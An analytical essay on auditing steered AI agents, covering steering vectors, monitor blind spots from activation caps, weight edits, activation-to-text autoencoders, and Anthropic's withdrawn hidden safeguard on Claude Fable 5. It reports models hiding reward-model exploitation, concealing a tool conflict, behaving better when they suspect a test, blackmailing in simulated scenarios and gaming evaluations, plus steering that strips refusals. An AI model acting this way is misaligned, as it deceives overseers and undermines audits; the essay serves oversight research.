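A steered agent includes both the model's weights and the steering directions, layers, strengths and triggers that the company's software applies. An auditor who receives only the weights tests a different system and would miss side effects of steering, such as the weaker refusals that Xiong and colleagues found with their JSON steering vector.

Auditors can avoid this problem by testing the finished product through its ordinary interface, as long as the company applies the same steering to their requests as to everyone else's. They can't confirm that from the replies alone. The company could also change a steering vector or its strength the day after the audit, and the weights would still match the copy that the auditors approved.

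Conditional steering adds a sampling problem. If an edit switches on for one prompt in 1,000, an audit with 500 independent prompts has a 61 per cent chance of never triggering it. The auditor would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of triggering it at least once, and might still not notice, because the reply would not be marked as edited.

### Prompts and steered states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that there is almost certainly no prompt that puts the unsteered model into the same internal state as the steered one. "Non-surjective" here means that some activations can't be produced by any prompt. An auditor who can't get the steered configuration therefore almost certainly can't reproduce its internal state by prompting the unsteered model.

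Take two different prompts, s and s′. Let r(s′, k) be the activation that the model naturally computes at token k of s′, at some chosen layer. Let r̃(s, i) be the activation at token i of s when software adds the same steering vector at every token. If the vector is a difference-in-means from at least two texts of each kind, then for any choice of prompts and positions

P( r̃(s, i) = r(s′, k) ) = 0

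The probability is over the model's weights. The theorem assumes that training started from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and took a finite number of steps, which is how developers normally train models. It also assumes that arithmetic is exact and that the MLPs use real-analytic functions, such as GELU or tanh, which equal their Taylor series around every point.

The proof begins with the squared distance between the two states:

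g(weights) = |r(s′, k) − r̃(s, i)|²

The function g is zero only if the states coincide. Every computation in g is real-analytic, including the averaging that produces the steering vector, so g is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (a − b)² is zero only on the line a = b, and two numbers drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal. Mishra and colleagues construct one set of weights for which g is above zero, so g is not zero everywhere, and the probability that any one prompt matches is zero. A context window of limited length allows only finitely many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

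An attacker could force a match by setting the steering vector to the exact difference between two prompts' states. A second theorem shows that the states would then match at one token but almost surely differ at the next.

### Different states, same text

Exact equality is a strict standard. The paper's version of the theorem for random vectors holds even if the vector is a billion times smaller than the activation, which is too small to change what the model writes. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that steering puts a model in an unusual state. A near match might be good enough for an auditor, but Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Real computers also round numbers, which makes exact matches possible in principle, although the experimental results held in a model rounded to four bits.

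The experiments are better evidence of a real gap. Mishra and colleagues steered three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, either to stop refusing or to take on an "evil" persona. They tried to work backwards from the activations to a prompt, testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. The search recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations every time, but with steered activations it failed at the first token. When they chose the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and that prompt produced unsteered replies.

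The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried longer ones. They placed up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. The long prompts and the steering both weakened refusal, but they changed the model's activations in different ways.

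A much simpler attack shows the same thing. The researchers forced the model to begin each reply with the word "Here" and measured how many of 572 harmful requests it answered.

| Model | No attack (%) | Reply begins with "Here" (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

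The researchers scored replies crudely, by searching them for set phrases, but the differences are large. In one caption they write that no real prompt produces steered behaviour. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which is about activations, and the first three rows are evidence against the claim. An auditor can often find a steered model's bad behaviour in the unsteered model by other means.

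The last row shows when that fails. This model had undergone latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for disturbances to its internal states, and it resisted every request in text. An auditor using only prompts would have passed it, although steering made it answer 91 per cent of the requests. Vectors built for other purposes can unintentionally have part of the same effect, even though no sensible company would deliberately steer its product that way.

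Mishra and colleagues are also right to draw the opposite lesson, that a model that fails under steering isn't necessarily unsafe for users who can only type. They want evaluators to report failures under steering separately from failures under prompting. The theorem hardly hinders an auditor who has the steered configuration, because ordinary prompts do reach steered states when the steering is on.

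### What a cap hides from a monitor

Even with the right model, an auditor may be unable to tell how far it was drifting before the software corrected it. If a cap has a floor τ along a direction v, the projection after the edit is

h′ · v = max(h · v, τ)

If steering sets a floor of 1.5 along a direction, states that read 0.5 and 1.4 both read 1.5 afterwards. A later monitor on the same direction can't separate them with any threshold, because steering raises every reading below the floor to the floor.

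Other edits remove different amounts of information about the original state. If an edit adds a known constant, an auditor can recover the original reading by subtracting it. Removing the projection onto v erases every original reading along v. Conditional addition can give different original readings the same final value. For example, if software adds 1 whenever the reading is below 1.5, a final reading of 2 could come from an edited state that began at 1 or an unedited state that was already at 2.

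The remedy for a cap is to store the reading p taken just before the edit. The monitor can then use p directly. Anyone who also has the edited activation can recover the original whenever p was below the floor, because the cap moved it only along v:

h = h′ − (τ − p)v

In the earlier worked example, the cap turned (0.5, 2) into (1.5, 2). If the original value of 0.5 was recorded, subtracting 1 along v recovers (0.5, 2). A task of 200 steps with 500 tokens each, capped at eight layers, produces 800,000 readings, which take up only 1.6 megabytes at two bytes each.

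The meaning of a reading depends on where the software takes it. At the first capped layer, the activation before the edit depends only on the text so far, because edits affect only later layers. The unsteered model would therefore give the same reading on the same text. At the next capped layer, the activation includes the effects of the first edit, so a healthy reading there may only mean that the first cap worked.

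A probe that uses the whole activation might still distinguish severe drift from mild, because the cap doesn't change the other coordinates. The agent's text might also reveal the difference. But an auditor can't tell from stored readings what the agent would have done without the cap. If severe drift is never followed by harm, the cap may be preventing it, or the drift may have been harmless anyway. To find out which, the auditor has to run some tasks in a sandbox with the cap off.

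### Steering written into the weights

An auditor could inspect the software that runs a model, find no steering in it, and still be testing a steered model, because changes to the weights can have the same effect as adding a vector while the model runs. An experiment from November 2026 is an example of this.

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without conventional training. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. The researchers present this as a new ability of frontier models to read and write weights directly.

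The small model's main failure was repeating itself until it ran out of space, which it did on 93 per cent of the problems. As Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between the two versions' average activations gave a direction u for looping, which is the standard difference-in-means method.

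Astra then edited the last weight matrix of the MLP in two layers. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed columns wⱼ, each multiplied by the current activity aⱼ of one unit. In each layer, Astra took the 64 columns that pushed most towards looping and changed them by

wⱼ ← wⱼ − 6(u · wⱼ)u

Summing over the edited columns gives the change in what the layer adds to the residual stream:

change = −6 × (sum of aⱼ(u · wⱼ)) × u

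This is a multiple of u at every token, and its strength depends on how active the edited units are. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, therefore call the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering. They see Astra more as a clever researcher using known techniques with synthetic data than as a new kind of optimiser. The algebra supports them, and a control that Barry takes from Astra's logs shows that the direction mattered. On a set of training problems, removing the looping component from every column in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, while editing along a random direction reached only 12.5 per cent.

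Weights can also contain a constant steering vector. Many networks have bias terms, constants added at each layer, and the vector could be added to these. Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms, but *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) found that training a tiny share of its weights concentrated the changes on internal channels whose values hardly vary. If a channel's value is always near k, a vector v can be added at strength α by adding αv/k to the weights that multiply that channel. This adds roughly αv at every token, as a bias term would. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

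An auditor who has the original weights can detect either kind. In Astra's edit, every changed column differs from the original by a multiple of u, so subtracting the original weights from the edited ones reveals that direction. The comparison has to be exact because the edits can be very small. Syed's smallest edit changed 140 weights, fewer than one in five million, and still raised accuracy from 15.4 to at least 39 per cent when the model had 4,096 tokens for each answer.

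Working out what a change does is harder than detecting it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their refusal direction. These models all differ from the originals, as their users expect, so a user couldn't tell from a mismatch whether the uploader had also added a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears.

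*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version, and reports that this helps auditors find hidden behaviours. It describes an ordinary MLP neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts, because the neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. On this view, trained models already contain many steering vectors, so an auditor can't treat "steered" and "unsteered" as different kinds of computation, but can usefully compare a model with a particular reference copy.

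### Translating activations into words

Access to a model's internals also lets auditors find things that prompts alone would miss. Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to put activations into words. One model turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which they measured as

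share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries and penalised the writing model when its text strayed too far from normal language.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version had answered an English message in Russian, and the explanations showed it treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompts had been translated. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in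 advance and relied on that answer, and a separate method confirmed this.

The method also detected evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. The researchers translated 50 random tokens from each reply into explanations and counted the reply as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of replies showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate was 4 per cent in real coding sessions, where the two flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. Since the count depends on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens, it is more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude thinks it is being tested.

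The explanations often contain false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers therefore use the explanations to form hypotheses, which they then check in other ways.

They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its developers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this. Auditing agents equipped with the autoencoder could identify this root cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the agents could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, search alone worked well and the new method added nothing. The output of an autoencoder reading a later layer never mentioned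 reward models, so an auditor could miss the cause by choosing the wrong layer.

An outside auditor would need the weights to do any of this, since both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model being audited. The auditor would also need the company to leave the explanations out of training. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking explanations would encourage it to satisfy the reader. Such training could make the whole translation misleading, whereas a cap erases differences along one direction.

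### Steering a model to forget that it is a test

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Anthropic's auditors therefore try to reduce this suspicion by steering. For Opus 4.6, they subtracted the activations on a neutral prompt from those on a matched prompt saying that the model was being tested. They then steered against the resulting vectors at every layer, at up to a tenth of a typical activation's length.

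Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether this affects awareness. In all six evaluations where they steered in both directions, adding the vectors raised the awareness found in the explanations, and subtracting them lowered it. A general disturbance would probably not produce opposite effects. The check is partly circular, because the steering edits the same activations that the autoencoder reads. But in the three audit tests where Claude had shown clear awareness, it also voiced less suspicion as the steering grew stronger.

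Steering can change what an audit finds. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but misbehaved in 8 per cent of cases in one trial that used a steering vector to suppress evaluation awareness. The natural interpretation is that the model had behaved safely in the standard tests because it recognised them as tests. Another possibility is that steering its activations in almost any direction would have weakened its safeguards.

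UK AISI's Model Transparency Team examined this possibility by repeating Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, in a simulated blackmail scenario. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed, changed the rate of blackmail as much as vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Smith's article is an AI-generated news summary, a weaker source than the team's own figures would be.

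To see why the control matters, suppose a model blackmails in 10 per cent of unsteered runs and 30 per cent of runs with the awareness vector. The auditor might attribute the 20 extra points to the loss of awareness. But if a book vector of the same size gives 29 per cent, the better estimate is

effect of lost awareness ≈ (30 − 10) − (29 − 10) = 1 point

These numbers are invented, but if Smith's account is accurate, the real difference was also close to zero. The finding means that auditors can't identify the cause of a rise in blackmail under steering from the rise alone. It doesn't show that GLM-5 behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, and UK AISI has separately reported signs that GLM-5 games evaluations.

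The evidence from Claude and GLM-5 may be compatible. Anthropic's vectors probably reduce awareness, as the autoencoder results suggest, but a change in conduct could still come from the disturbance that adding any vector causes. An auditor should therefore run many unrelated vectors of the same length at the same layers, and attribute an effect to awareness only if it is clearly larger than the effects of those vectors. Rewriting the test to look more like ordinary use avoids the problem entirely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote eleven evaluations this way, measured awareness stayed the same or fell in all of them, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

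### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Comparisons with random directions are just as important when steering is supposed to make a model safer. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect backdoored models, but steering along it worked no better than along random directions. They found no one edit that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left those models usable.

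Steering was more effective when they computed the direction from the trigger itself, but a person who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers by learning steering vectors that produce the backdoored behaviour and then interpreting them. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, an auditor can't assume that steering will find or remove a backdoor.

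Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. In these tests, the model usually only has to score one letter above three others at a single token. If steering lowers all four scores equally, the model still picks the right letter. A written answer depends on hundreds of successive choices, and errors accumulate as they do over the steps of a long task. If steering has a 1 per cent chance of derailing the text at each token, a 300-token answer stays on track only about 5 per cent of the time.

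General knowledge tests are a common check on steered models, and many are multiple-choice. An auditor should therefore also have the agent write full answers and carry out whole tasks, with and without steering, and compare the results.

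## Whether users must be told: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Auditors with enough access can compare an agent's behavior with and without steering. Ordinary users see only its replies, so they can take steering into account only if the company tells them about it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard meant to weaken certain answers without the user knowing. Anthropic withdrew it within days.

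### The safeguard and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two have the same weights, but Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners, while Fable 5 was for everyone and had extra safeguards. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), described three of these: classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competitor). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and Anthropic promised to tell the user every time. This arrangement, called a visible fallback, affected less than 5 per cent of sessions on average.

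Anthropic described a fourth safeguard in the model's 319-page system card but not in the launch post. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards, unlike the others, "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, applying steering vectors or fine-tuning only a few weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

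Researchers and developers protested within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be told, as already happened with cybersecurity and biology requests. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, so the hidden version was in use for about two days.

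On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to both models for a different reason. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique had prompted the US government to impose export controls on them. Fable 5 was available again by 1 July.

### What was running

The original passage gave examples of methods and used the future tense, so it doesn't show what Anthropic had switched on. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) says the initial version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and refers to the version "we launched". Anthropic had therefore deployed a hidden safeguard that altered the model while it was in use.

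Neither passage specifies which of the three methods Anthropic used. Runtime modification describes steering vectors well, but a company can also rewrite a prompt or load a small set of fine-tuned weights for a single request. Anthropic plausibly steered Fable 5 in public use, but its documents don't establish that it did. The 0.03 per cent figure was a forecast, not a count of affected requests.

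The revised card kept some information about the hidden version in its section on model welfare. Early prototypes made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, with apparent distress. Anthropic tracked this through the model's behaviour and internal probes, and reports that the launched version caused no additional apparent distress. Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. The model prefers the visible fallback but still has some concerns about it.

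Anthropic explained the safeguard more fully to Claude than to the customers whose work it could affect. The failed prototypes also matter to those customers because they show that trying to limit a model's abilities can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer didn't want.

According to the revised card, when the new version flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus answers and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the programming interface get a refusal with a reason and a category, unless they have opted in to automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch. Software that runs an agent can read the category and pause the task, try another model or alert a person. Under the hidden version, the agent would have continued working from a weakened answer.

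### The reasons for secrecy

Anthropic limited Fable 5 because the model might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit also restrains people who are willing to break those terms.

These reasons for restricting the model would apply equally to a visible restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it hid the safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard to find out what it catches, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

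Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to get around. Suppose one rewording in 20 gets a forbidden request past the classifier. With a visible fallback, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average and knows immediately which one worked. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets 20 plausible answers and has to work out which one is sound, which could mean running all of them if they are training code. To make a visible safeguard equally hard to get around, the company would probably have to flag more requests, including harmless ones. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives.

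But secrecy works least well against its intended targets, well-funded AI companies, which can run the code, measure the results and compare them with another model's. They would also know to do so, because the system card had announced the policy. A student or a small research group would find a weakened answer much harder to detect.

The terms of service are a weaker justification than they seem. They ban using Claude to build a competitor, but the safeguard responded to the content of a request, so it could also affect a university group that studies distributed training and has no such plans. Even when a customer does break the terms, that is a good reason to refuse service, but not obviously a reason to supply a worse answer as if it were the model's best.

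### Who has reason to be suspicious

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Even if such a safeguard is rarely used, users could suspect it whenever they get a bad answer. Anthropic expected the effect to be concentrated in a few organisations, so users there have more reason for suspicion than others.

If those organisations produced 0.1 per cent of all traffic and received all the weakened answers, the safeguard would affect 0.03 / 0.1, or 30 per cent, of their requests. If they were heavy users and produced 1 per cent of traffic, it would affect 3 per cent. Suppose also that a tenth of the model's other answers are bad for ordinary reasons, and that every weakened answer is bad. If the safeguard affects a share s of someone's requests, the chance that a given bad answer is a weakened one is

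s / (s + 0.1(1 − s))

| User | Requests affected (%) | Bad answers that are weakened ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Affected organisation, if the group produces 1% of traffic | 3 | 24 |
| Affected organisation, if the group produces 0.1% of traffic | 30 | 81 |

The traffic shares and the rate of ordinary bad answers are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend much on them. Most users would almost always be wrong to blame the safeguard for a bad answer, while someone who builds training infrastructure could easily be right. Since nothing marks a weakened answer, users can't tell which group they belong to, and far more people would worry about the safeguard than it affected.

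A hidden safeguard would mislead researchers who measure what models can do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks in a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88 per cent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. Anthropic could explain the difference because the visible safeguards had left a record that 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials had switched to Opus 4.8. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the remaining trials, switching lowered the score on the affected trials by about 18 points. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score and reported it as the model's real ability.

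Hidden weakening could also be mistaken for sabotage by a misaligned model. The system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way such a model could do harm. A developer that caught Claude writing subtly poor training code could not tell whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic's safeguard was working as designed. Companies that look for signs of sabotage in their models' work need to be able to rule out the safeguard as the cause.

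### Anthropic's commercial interest

The safeguard protected Anthropic's lead as well as public safety. Anthropic introduced it a little over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why AI research didn't get a visible classifier when biology and cybersecurity did. He took the inconsistency as a sign that the measure was more about competition than safety. Anthropic later said that a visible safeguard would have taken longer to build. These explanations could both be true, and a measure with a commercial motive can also be justified on safety grounds. But when a restriction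 is hidden, outsiders can't check whether it stays within its stated limits, as they could with a visible one, and have to trust a company that gains from making it broader.

### Concealment, steering and restriction

The critics made several different complaints, and steering was the least prominent. Concealment seems to have mattered far more than the number of people affected. Anthropic introduced visible and hidden safeguards on the same day, so the reactions can be compared. The visible ones were triggered much more often, and people complained that they were too sensitive. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Lambert found them potentially frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. The hidden safeguard, which Anthropic expected to affect 0.03 per cent of traffic, drew accusations of sabotage, including from AI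 safety experts who usually side with the company.

The complaint about concealment would be the same without steering. If Anthropic had secretly added an instruction to the prompt or passed the request to Opus 4.8, users would still have received a worse answer without knowing it. The original passage listed prompt changes alongside steering vectors.

All AI companies shape their models' answers in ways users never see, through training and hidden instructions, and few people expect a notice about every such choice. A defender could cite this in support of the Fable 5 safeguard, but those choices usually set how a model behaves in general. The safeguard picked out particular requests and made the model do worse on them than it could, while the user had every reason to think the answer was its best. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically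 misaligned". That description is debatable because the model was doing what its developer intended, but it was not doing what the user had asked for.

If Anthropic had told users about the steering, the complaint about concealment would have largely disappeared. The objections to steering itself would remain, such as its side effects on other safeguards and the difficulty of testing a steered model from outside. Falling back to Opus 4.8 avoids most of these problems too, because Anthropic has tested and released Opus separately. A visible fallback is therefore a better way to withhold an ability than steering, even when users are told about the steering.

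When steering is meant to keep an agent working properly, as with a cap that keeps its activations in their usual range, it could do less harm than switching to a weaker model halfway through a long task. A general notice might be enough for such a cap, because the user still gets the agent's best work. But a user whose answer has been deliberately weakened needs to be told at that moment, so they can look for help elsewhere.

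Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible did not resolve their objections. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop refusing these requests altogether. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that limits on biology and AI would hold back research on diseases such as cancer. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

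Howard proposed the reverse in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). The leading lab would agree not to use its top model for frontier work, while everyone else could, so that by definition the frontier wouldn't advance. But the frontier would advance as soon as another lab used the model to build a better one. Howard's point about the imbalance of power is stronger than the proposed solution. Anthropic's stated concern about the overall pace of AI development does raise the question of why its own use should be exempt.

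### Trust and visible limits after June

On 11 June, Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but added that the change did not fully restore trust. Developers had complained earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its coding tool, and made it worse.

In July, many users again became suspicious, convinced that Fable 5 had become less capable while it was away. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the weights hadn't changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Visible fallback didn't prevent the rumour, perhaps because some people missed the notices or judged the model by results that didn't mention them. But outsiders could identify the cause, which would have been much harder if Fable 5 itself had been giving deliberately weaker answers.

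In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said that its users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the visible safeguards' interventions. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, to bring 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent fewer per session on cybersecurity.

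Anthropic kept the restriction on frontier model development. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips among the requests that can trigger a visible fallback in Fable 5 and 5.1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger a fallback through material its user never typed. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

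The page also says that Anthropic charges for requests blocked before the model responds if they concern biology, distillation or frontier model development, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. This is a partial answer to probing. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $200, a small obstacle for a company that trains frontier models. However, Anthropic could also use the pattern of blocked requests to identify an attacker.

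Anthropic says these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September, but it gives no figures and compares them only with its other safeguards. Still, if a visible classifier for frontier development could become one of the company's more precise ones within three months, hiding the safeguard was justified at most during the launch. Even then, Anthropic could have avoided hiding it by releasing Fable 5 later or by accepting more false positives at first, and it eventually did the latter.

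The descriptions of Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, are less specific about this restriction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card by Mowshowitz (2026), says that they differ only in that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, "primarily in biology and cybersecurity". A customer who wants to build training infrastructure with Fable 5.2 can't tell from either description whether the limit on frontier model development still applies.

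## How steering could be made open to inspection

A customer who can't tell from a company's documents which limits apply to a model has to trust the company. A company that steers its agents could make its claims easier to check through a few design choices. Each choice has drawbacks, usually for the company, while users and auditors get most of the benefit.

### Who may set or change a direction

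If only the developer's safety team can set steering directions, auditors have a single list to check, but companies that build products on the model can't steer it to suit their needs. Allowing those companies to upload their own vectors lets them do this, but a company could then upload a vector that removes refusals. A reasonable compromise is to let companies choose from a short menu of tested directions, like the one that would limit a self-steering agent.

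The developer must also decide whether one team can change a steering direction alone. People who stand to gain from a broader restriction shouldn't be the only ones to approve it. Anthropic stood to gain in this way with Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Requiring a second approval would slow urgent fixes, but the company could allow emergency changes that expire after three days unless another team has tested them.

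### Always on or on a trigger

Steering that is always on is the easiest to audit because auditors can see its effects on any request, but it exposes every user to its side effects. Steering that turns on only when triggered spares most users those side effects but gives auditors more states to test. Ten independent triggers can be on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and an auditor may never set off a rare trigger by chance. A test switch that forces a chosen edit on would easily solve the problem of rare triggers, as long as the company keeps the switch away from attackers.

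Some triggers are also easier to understand than others. Nobody can tell from a probe's thousands of learned weights what will activate it. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) proposes writing triggers as rules that people can read, share and edit.

### GAVEL's readable rules

GAVEL's rules combine "cognitive elements", which are small units of behaviour or subject matter such as making a threat, building trust or discussing tax. The researchers defined 23 elements and collected 300 short example texts for each. They asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded the outputs of the model's attention blocks as it wrote. They then trained a small neural network to recognise the elements from these activations.

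A rule joins elements with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the rule for tax scams fires if the model both makes a threat and discusses tax at any point in the conversation. The system can then stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations. The paper tests only whether the rules fire when they should, so it doesn't show how well they would work as triggers for steering.

The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral 7B, with 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects for each kind. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations not flagged.

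| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy (%) | Harmless conversations flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96 | under 1 |
| Classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.97 | 92 | 7 |
| Llama Guard 4, a guard model | 0.87 | 93 | 3 |
| Trigger from Lee and colleagues' conditional steering | 0.68 | 59 | 60 |

The last row is a bad result for conditional steering, but a poor set-up may be partly responsible. That trigger had an AUROC of 0.08 on tax scams, so reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.92.

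GPT-4 matched GAVEL on plain conversations when given a description of what to look for. When the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught 12 per cent of conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL caught more than 85 per cent in every category. GAVEL added less than 1 per cent to the time per token.

The false-alarm rate in the table is probably too low. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, so the detector may have learned that model's style. GAVEL flagged 8.8 per cent of the ordinary conversations in one public collection and 0.8 per cent in another.

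Long agent tasks would make this worse if a rule looks back over the whole task. Suppose two elements each appear innocently in 1 per cent of steps, independently. Both would appear in the same step only once in 10,000 steps, but there is a 75 per cent chance that both would appear at some point in a 200-step task, so rules for agents would need to look back over far fewer steps.

The main advantage of readable rules is that outsiders can find mistakes in them. The rule for election propaganda fires whenever the model creates content and the subject is electoral politics, so a reader can see that it also covers a neutral voter guide. The paper's phishing rule contains a small mistake, because the readable version has an element for granting access where the formula beside it has one for providing something. A similar mistake in a probe's weights would be almost impossible to spot.

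SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares the planned public library of rules to Snort and YARA, the shared rule sets that security teams use to recognise attacks and malware. It describes GAVEL as still a research project. The rules are plain text and can be reused across models, but each company has to train its own detector, so the same rule may flag different conversations in different products. An auditor therefore has to test the detector as well as read the rule.

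### What to log

According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. Such a log could look ordinary even if the agent had been steered. A steering log also needs to record the direction, layers, strength and trigger of each intervention. It needs the activation's reading along that direction before the change as well, because a cap overwrites the original value.

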